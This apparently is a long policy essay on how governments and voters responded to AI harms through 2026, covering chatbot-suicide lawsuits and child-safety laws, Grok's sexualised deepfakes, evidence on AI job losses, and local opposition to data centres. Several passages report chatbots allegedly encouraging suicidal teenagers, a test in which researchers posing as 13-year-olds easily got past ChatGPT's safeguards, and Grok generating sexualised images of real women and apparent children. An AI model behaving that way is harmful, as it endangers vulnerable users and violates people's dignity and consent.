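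The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so the strict standards of product liability law do not apply. The families argue that it is a product, and that its design was defective because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Even if they win that argument, they must still prove that the defect led to the deaths.

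On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. To win, a state has to show that OpenAI misled the public, which may be easier than showing what caused a particular death. OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reports that Meta had agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle nearly every state's claims that its social media harmed children.

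### Do chatbots cause suicides?

A suicide is much harder to trace to a chatbot than missing limbs were to thalidomide. Such birth defects had been very rare before the drug went on sale, so a sudden cluster of them pointed to a new cause. Suicide is common, and about 49,000 Americans die by it each year. By mid-2025 about a third of American adults had used ChatGPT. If users killed themselves at the same rate as other people, roughly 16,000 of those deaths would be among users even if the chatbot had no effect. A list of users who died, however long, therefore can't show that chatbots are to blame.

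OpenAI's figures have the same limit. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate measures how often ChatGPT has to respond to someone in danger, but not how often its response makes things worse.

Chat logs are better evidence because they record what the chatbot wrote and when. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, Habib said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions. He believes these discussions persuaded Mathias that a person of good character was bound to suffer. But nobody can tell from a log what the user would have done without the chatbot, and each side in a lawsuit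 picks the passages that help its case.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds and asking about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 53 percent of 1,200 responses harmful. They were trying to get dangerous answers, so an ordinary child would probably see fewer, but the test showed that the safeguards were easy to get past.

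The nearest thing to an experiment on users is a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 981 adults. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, by contrast, 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died.

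Together, this evidence makes it plausible that chatbots contributed to some deaths, but it doesn't show whether they raise or lower the number of suicides overall. Legislators acted without knowing this. Their decision can be defended, because a chatbot that encourages a child to die needs fixing even if other users are better off for having it.

### California and New York

The first federal response came in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they imposed no restrictions.

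California moved faster because it already had a bill, SB 243, which State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Adam Raine died. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, about 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death and seven weeks after the Raines filed their suit. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots* quotes him on "truly horrific and tragic examples" of young people harmed by technology.

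SB 243 imposes light duties on chatbot companies. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI if the users might otherwise think it was a person. They must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and refer them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children, because he feared that it would amount to a ban. Contra Costa News' *Governor signs social media warning label and nudification legislation* (2025) reports that supporters of the vetoed bill promised to try again.

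Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, revived much of what Newsom had rejected a year earlier. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits. They must alert a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Only a parent can change the default limits on a child's hours and on how much the chatbot remembers. Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026, 17 months after Adam's death. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

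New York instead banned particular behaviour. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*, and so did the Assembly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes her as saying there had been "too many tragic incidents". At the signing she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died.

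New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars companies from offering twelve chatbot features to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has a personal relationship with the child. It may not flatter, offer personal opinions, produce sexual material, promote self-harm or encourage secrecy. The company must check ages before it offers these features to anyone. A user's word is enough to show that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, and the attorney general can seek the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

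In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse counted twelve states that had some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026.

### Age limits and a bankruptcy

Companies began setting their own limits before the states required them. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations that November, about a year after Garcia's suit. OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

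Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes Character.AI's chief executive, who blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that mentions high costs as well as potential liabilities from lawsuits. The deaths contributed to the company's failure, but the company says AI entertainment proved expensive to develop, so it might have struggled anyway. It may also have lost users by banning minors.

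Character.AI's service stayed open despite the bankruptcy. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, and Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction. A court must still approve the sale, and the company says the chatbots will keep running.

### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into nude pictures, and spread them on Snapchat. Some of the pictures stayed up for almost nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted Snapchat. Boys at a New Jersey school had made similar pictures of girls there, including Francesca Mani, also 14. Berry and Mani both went to Washington to ask for a law.

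Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, 19 months after the Texas pictures appeared. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the FTC enforces that duty.

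Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the 48-hour rule, and the worst known outbreak of such images came during that year.

### Millions of images from Grok

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave users of his social network X an easy way to edit any picture there with its chatbot, Grok. Many people told Grok to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly beneath the victim's own photograph.

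The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that users had made with the feature, and classed about 65 percent as sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which implies about 23,000 in total. The group counted people in swimwear and did not look at users' requests, so it could not tell how many of those pictured had consented, or whether the original photographs were already revealing. The *New York Times* used a narrower definition and estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 200,000 a day. These made up at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million images it posted in that time. Neither figure is a count of victims.

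Governments responded within weeks:

- Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines soon followed.
- Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations that month.
- Britain made it a crime to create such images, or to ask for their creation, from 6 February.

Britain could act so quickly because Parliament had passed the new offence in June 2025, and ministers had only to bring it into force.

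xAI limited image-making on X to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later, it said that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. All three Asian countries had lifted their blocks by early February, after the company promised safeguards. Italy had lifted its suspension of ChatGPT in the same way and after about as long.

The Take It Down Act did little to help victims of Grok deepfakes. Its 48-hour removal rule did not take effect until 19 May 2026. The act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures fell outside it. It punishes people who publish images and platforms that fail to remove them, but the anger in January was mostly directed at the company that had supplied the tool.

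In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to amend the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that make such images.

### Why both parties voted for these laws

The obvious explanation is that the victims are sympathetic, and few politicians want to vote against the parents of a dead child or a schoolgirl whose classmates have humiliated her. Even opponents of state AI rules make an exception for children. When Trump told his staff in December 2025 to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, he exempted child safety laws. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are Republicans.

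But sympathy was not enough to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, which bereaved parents also supported. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, and the House never voted on it that year. The bill would have given social media companies a general duty to protect minors from harms such as depression and eating disorders, and critics said companies would respond by removing lawful material. The Take It Down Act was narrower, covering only one kind of image, which hardly anyone defends.

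A clear cause also mattered, though more for images than for chatbots. A fake nude picture is itself the harm, so nobody needs a statistical study to establish the cause. In the suicide cases, the public could read alarming passages from the chats, which made the cause seem clear while lawyers and researchers were still arguing about it.

The remedies were narrow enough for the industry to accept. OpenAI could support Adam's Law because it let the company keep offering ChatGPT to teenagers. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on frontier models in 2024, after much of the industry opposed it.

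Most of these rules restrict use, including the age limits, New York's banned features and Britain's new offence. The Take It Down Act governs what people do with an image once they have it. A few rules restrict release. California now requires a risk assessment before a company offers a companion chatbot, and another of its laws imposes a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, as DanvilleSanRamon reports. The Asian blocks also restricted release while they lasted, as does the European ban on image tools. None of these rules limits how capable the models that companies train may be, although New York's power to have algorithms destroyed could apply to a model after training.

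### Free speech, privacy and access to help

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the 48-hour rule in the Take It Down Act. Platforms have little time to check a complaint and aren't liable if they remove a lawful picture by mistake, so their safest course is to delete whatever anyone complains about. A politician could use this to suppress an embarrassing but genuine photograph. Supporters reply that the rule covers only intimate images, that the person complaining must sign the request, and that within days a picture can spread too widely to be removed. They are right about the need for speed, but the act could have required platforms to let people contest a removal.

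New York's chatbot law is a harder case because it bans flattery and opinions that would be legal from a person. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". One reply is that the state is regulating product design, as it would for a toy. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech, so it is unclear whether that reply would succeed.

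Age checks affect adults as well, since a company can't identify the children without checking everyone. People may have to hand over an identity document or a face scan, which hackers could then steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to prove their age. To reduce this risk, New York's law requires companies to delete the information immediately after the check and to offer at least one method that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous. In California, a phone or app store passes the user's age bracket to the chatbot company, so the company doesn't need to see a document. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in June 2025, but it has not ruled on checks for general conversation.

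These protections make age checks less intrusive but less reliable. A parent can enter the wrong age when setting up a phone. Software that estimates age from a face is often wrong by a few years, so it will turn away some adults and admit some 16-year-olds.

The Business Council, a New York lobby group, argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would cover educational and research tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The law exempts chatbots that can discuss only customer service, research or technical help, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT does not qualify. A company could comply by building a plainer version for teenagers, or it could block them if it decides that is cheaper.

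One of New York's twelve bans might make chatbots less safe for the children who most need help. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The ban is meant to stop companies from using what a child confides to build intimacy. But the text has no exception for emergencies, so if a child mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot might have to ignore them on Tuesday. The attorney general can write rules to carry out the law, and could perhaps use them to clarify how it applies in a crisis.

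## Job losses and data centres

Krueger suggested that job losses could create the political will to stop AI. So far they have led to little more than rules requiring employers to disclose when AI is behind a mass layoff. Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, has achieved much more. New York paused data centre construction for a year, and voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballots on a single day. Few workers can say that they lost a job to AI, whereas the parents who campaigned for chatbot laws could say exactly whom they had lost, and people who live beside a proposed data centre know before building begins that they will be affected.

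### Machine-breakers and Parliament

In the early nineteenth century, English workers who attacked machines provoked harsher criminal laws and won no lasting legal limits on machinery. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the attacks spread to the wool and cotton districts further north. The stocking frame was more than two centuries old by then, and many of the Nottinghamshire workers objected mainly to employers who used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and who cut wages. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York.

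The workers had tried legal methods too. Wool workers had asked Parliament to enforce a law from the 1550s that banned gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth, but Parliament repealed it in 1809. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the stocking trade, but the Lords rejected it. The harm and anger were obvious and a proposal was ready, but hardly any of the workers could vote, and ministers at war with France wanted British industry to grow.

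In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking followed across 45 counties. They became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the name signed on threatening letters to farmers.

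Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those recorded in farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent in the rest. That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also used differences in soil. Soil affected how much wheat farmers grew, wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and riots could not change the soil. Parishes whose soil made machines more likely also had more riots.

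This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, as long as soil affected riots only through the machines. But wheat-growing parishes may have differed in other ways, such as how many labourers they hired for the winter. Caprettini and Voth also found less rioting near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, which suggests that losing a job to a machine causes less anger when other jobs are available.

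The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of them, but hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, told magistrates not to advise farmers to give up their machines. Many farmers gave them up anyway, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The labourers had restricted the use of the machines for a time by frightening their owners, without legal support.

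The comparison with AI is limited because American workers can vote. But they will vote to restrict AI only if they believe it has harmed them, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is taking jobs comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up the work. Exposed occupations include software development and customer service.

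They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

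The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline, but that figure is not directly comparable with the latest one because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. By the newer, simpler measure, the gap has grown by four percentage points, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent.

The 19 percent figure measures the gap in employment between the exposed group and the other group, not the share of these jobs that AI has destroyed. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer becomes a care worker, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other. Both changes widen the gap, even though the graduate has a job. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

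Several findings point towards AI as a cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. Some critics blamed higher interest rates, which discourage hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the economists replied that rates poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell more than other hiring, and that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

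Other findings count against AI as the cause. Exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

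The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked for disruption across the whole economy and found hardly any. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers report that the mix of occupations changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than after the arrival of computers or the internet, but that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from such jobs. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

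These results conflict less than they appear to. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up a small part of the workforce, so even a large fall in their employment would barely change the national mix of jobs. The Yale researchers accept that their method could miss a problem of that size, and the Stanford economists agree that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

The findings of Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, are harder to reconcile with the payroll study. They used the government's monthly household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. Because unemployment in this group always rises in summer, by nearly two percentage points, they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young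 people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one raised the rate by almost two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they measure different things. A graduate who settles for a job in a café is not unemployed. The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest rise. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reasonably calls the research on how AI affects demand for workers inconclusive. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but nobody has established by how much.

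The way the harm occurs also limits the political pressure it creates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the changes came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and that few came from dismissals or resignations. An applicant who hears nothing back cannot tell whether AI was the reason, and has no laid-off colleagues to protest with.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies blame AI for a growing number of layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. By its count, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

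Total announced job cuts fell over the same period to 692,510, down 41 percent from 2025, when the federal government was cutting staff on a huge scale (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts blamed on AI rose by about 88,000 while all cuts fell by about 478,000. These figures count planned cuts, some of which companies will carry out over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

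An employer's explanation for layoffs is poor evidence of their cause. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic can tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, which sounds better than admitting a mistake. A company that fears bad publicity over AI can blame the economy instead. A company may also lay people off to help pay for its data centres, in which case AI led to the layoffs without doing anybody's work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast, which is that a company citing AI should name the work it changes.

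Whether employers attribute layoffs to AI depends on who is asking, as New York's experience shows. Employers there must notify the state before large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none blamed AI or automation. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Some of the layoffs may have had nothing to do with AI, but in the same period employers across the country were publicly saying that AI had contributed to tens of thousands of cuts.

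### Laws that require an explanation

California went further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 951. Employers that must already give notice of mass layoffs, relocations or closures will have to include information about AI if it wholly or substantially caused the job losses. State officials will publish a summary every quarter. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. The law takes effect in July 2027. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Littler, notes that the sixty-day notice period and the penalties stay the same.

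Connecticut enacted a similar disclosure rule in June 2026, and it took effect in October. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (2025) in November 2025. Under the bill, businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs linked to AI. The Senate sent the bill to a committee, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, but neither chamber has passed it.

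An employer can obey any of these laws and still replace its entire staff with AI. The laws may lead to stronger rules later, as California's data-breach law did by exposing ChoicePoint's leak to the rest of the country. But investigators can check whether thieves have obtained a file, while it is partly a matter of opinion whether AI "substantially" caused a layoff, and the employer is the first to make that judgment.

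Newsom signed a stricter law the same day, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) also reports that employers may no longer use biometric data to predict workers' emotions. These rules restrict how employers may use the technology to manage workers, but do not stop them from abolishing those workers' jobs.

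Attempts to protect jobs directly have mostly failed. California's legislators voted by wide margins to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, and the Teamsters union supported the bill to protect both safety and jobs. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2023 and a similar bill in 2024, and in April 2026 the state authorised driverless trucks.

Hollywood's screenwriters won protections against AI in 2023 by striking for 148 days. Their contract bars studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. Unlike a 23-year-old looking for a first job, the writers had a union and could halt production.

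Legislators also have reason to hesitate before restricting AI to protect jobs. A state that stopped employers from using AI would risk losing them to its neighbours, and its consumers would lose any savings from the technology. Governments have traditionally helped displaced workers with benefits or retraining rather than restricting the technology that displaced them. That may be the better policy if AI mostly changes which jobs people do. It would be much less adequate if AI could eventually do most jobs, but the evidence so far does not show that happening.

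### Power, water and noise

Data centres employ many people during construction but relatively few afterwards. Their neighbours complain about diesel generators, cooling fans that run day and night, demand for water and higher electricity bills. Local officials can respond without a new approach to AI policy, because developers usually need planning permission, which officials already have the power to refuse.

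The complaint about water is much stronger in some places than in others. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. That is less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day, but it excludes the water power stations use to generate the centres' electricity. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's research commission found in 2024 that most used no more water than a large office building. A few used far more, and one such site can be a serious problem in a dry county.

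New York imposed a one-year pause on data-centre construction in July 2026. The pause is a much blunter restriction than any of the rules on chatbots, because data centres also serve banks, hospitals and video streaming.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. According to *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026), they voted against data centres in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

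The votes took place where opposition was already strong, because opponents usually have to organise before a measure reaches the ballot. Towns that welcomed a data centre, or never noticed one, had no reason to hold a vote, so the result does not mean that 98 percent of American towns would reject one. Pandey also notes that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, both linked to data centres, lost their seats. Democrats gained across the country that night, so it is hard to say how much data centres contributed.

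### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

A data centre's effect on household electricity bills depends on whether the local grid has spare capacity. Much of what households pay for electricity covers fixed costs such as wires and power stations. If the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer shares those costs and can lower everyone else's bills. If it does not, the new customer bids up the price of scarce power, and the utility may have to build more capacity, with households paying part of the cost.

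Researchers have found both effects. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared states from 2019 to 2024 and found that electricity prices had generally risen less where demand had grown more. They attributed many of the increases elsewhere to spending on local wires, storm and wildfire damage, and natural gas prices.

PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available in future years. The total cost for the year beginning in June 2025 was $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. The grid's independent market monitor recalculated the auction's result without the demand from existing and expected data centres, and concluded that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the cost. That is about $140 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part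 of it. New Jersey's regulator announced that typical household bills would rise by 17 to 20 percent in June 2025, mainly because of the auction.

Virginia's research commission found that data centres had been paying their share of costs up to 2024. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040, before inflation, because the state would need many new power stations and lines.

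The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills is therefore well founded in the PJM grid region, which includes Ohio and New Jersey, and weaker where the grid still has spare capacity. Outside PJM, higher bills may instead reflect the cost of repairing storm damage. The comparison of states ends in 2024, before much of the recent construction, so it may understate the current effect of data centres.

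These costs are also easier to prevent than lost jobs. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff requiring new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they need, even if they use less. Developers' requests to the company then fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13. The rule discouraged speculative projects without banning data centres, and it protected other customers if a data centre never opened.

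### Votes about AI or about neighbours

The November measures were about what could be built near voters' homes, not whether companies should train more capable models. Pandey describes them as the first time AI was on the ballot, which is true in the sense that the rush to build AI is the reason for most of the large new sites. But the main complaints would apply just as well to a data centre used for something other than AI.

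Politicians have mostly interpreted the votes as being about costs. Chuck Schumer named protecting consumers from higher energy bills among his priorities, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) predicts that he will lead the new Senate. Democrats also plan bills on testing and liability in response to other events.

Even so, unease about AI probably made the opposition stronger. People will put up with noise from a hospital or factory they value, but polls show wide public concern about AI. A family worried about its children's job prospects has less reason to accept a higher bill for the sake of AI. Some national campaigners link the two issues explicitly. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, he argued that democracy needed time to catch up with AI and spoke about workers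 losing their jobs.

If data centres paid all their own costs, residents who care about bills and water should drop their objections, while those who object to AI should not. No ballot has offered voters a clear choice on those terms. The complaints and the politicians' response suggest that local effects were the main reason for most of the votes, with distrust of AI adding to the majorities. If so, opposition to data centres could shrink quickly once companies supply their own power and install quieter cooling.

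Local opposition to data centres has one advantage over other campaigns to restrict AI, because its supporters don't have to agree about AI. A farmer protecting a well and a campaigner worried about human extinction can vote for the same measure, although the farmer would be satisfied if the developer chose another county.

### Slowing construction or moving it

When a local government rejects a data centre, the developer often chooses another county. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre that needed to join the city to use its water. The developer kept planning to build on the same site, outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that used far less water. The council's vote protected the city's water supply, one of the main concerns, but did not stop the data centre.

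Restricting data centres can also push them from one country to another. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much of its electricity and land, and did not accept applications again until 2022. Developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and it soon became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. The pause saved electricity in Singapore but did much less to limit the region's computing power.

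Opposition has still delayed projects and cost the industry money. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion worth of American data centre projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was blocked, and some of those projects may have found other sites. By comparison, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025.

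New York's pause is unlikely to slow AI much by itself. The state has never been the centre of the industry, a year is short compared with the time it takes to plan a large site and connect it to the grid, and developers can train models wherever there is enough power. Similar pauses in Virginia and Texas would have a larger effect, because developers already wait years for grid connections in many places, and each large area that closes makes the remaining sites scarcer and more expensive.

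If a limit on data centres caused a real shortage, it might make AI more expensive for the public some time before it slowed the development of the most capable models. AI companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions. A company that ran short could keep training and raise its prices or limit free use, particularly if it feared falling behind a rival.

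## Restrictions argued from catastrophic risk

People who want AI restricted because of catastrophic risk cannot point to harm that has already happened, as a data centre's neighbours can with noise or higher bills. Yet by June 2026 they had won laws in California, New York and the European Union that require the biggest AI developers to plan for disasters. That month the US government also kept two frontier models off the market for more than two weeks because of what people might do with them. The laws mostly make companies write down how they manage the danger, and none of these measures stopped anyone from training a more capable model.

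### Three public statements

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but no major lab announced a pause.

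The signatories argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. Developers should therefore have to justify their confidence that a system is safe, with stronger justification for systems that could have larger effects. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write rules to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". American drug law shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers in much the same way, but only after people had died. The signatories' precedents for stopping early were human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and experiments that make germs more dangerous. They also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, so even this letter did not rest on catastrophic risk alone.

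Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement gave no reasons and proposed no rule. It carried weight because of who signed it, since the people running AI companies were publicly agreeing that their own product might cause human extinction.

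The third statement, for which the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures in October 2025, went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no set end date, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) notes that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed. The institute's website now lists more than 134,000 signatories.

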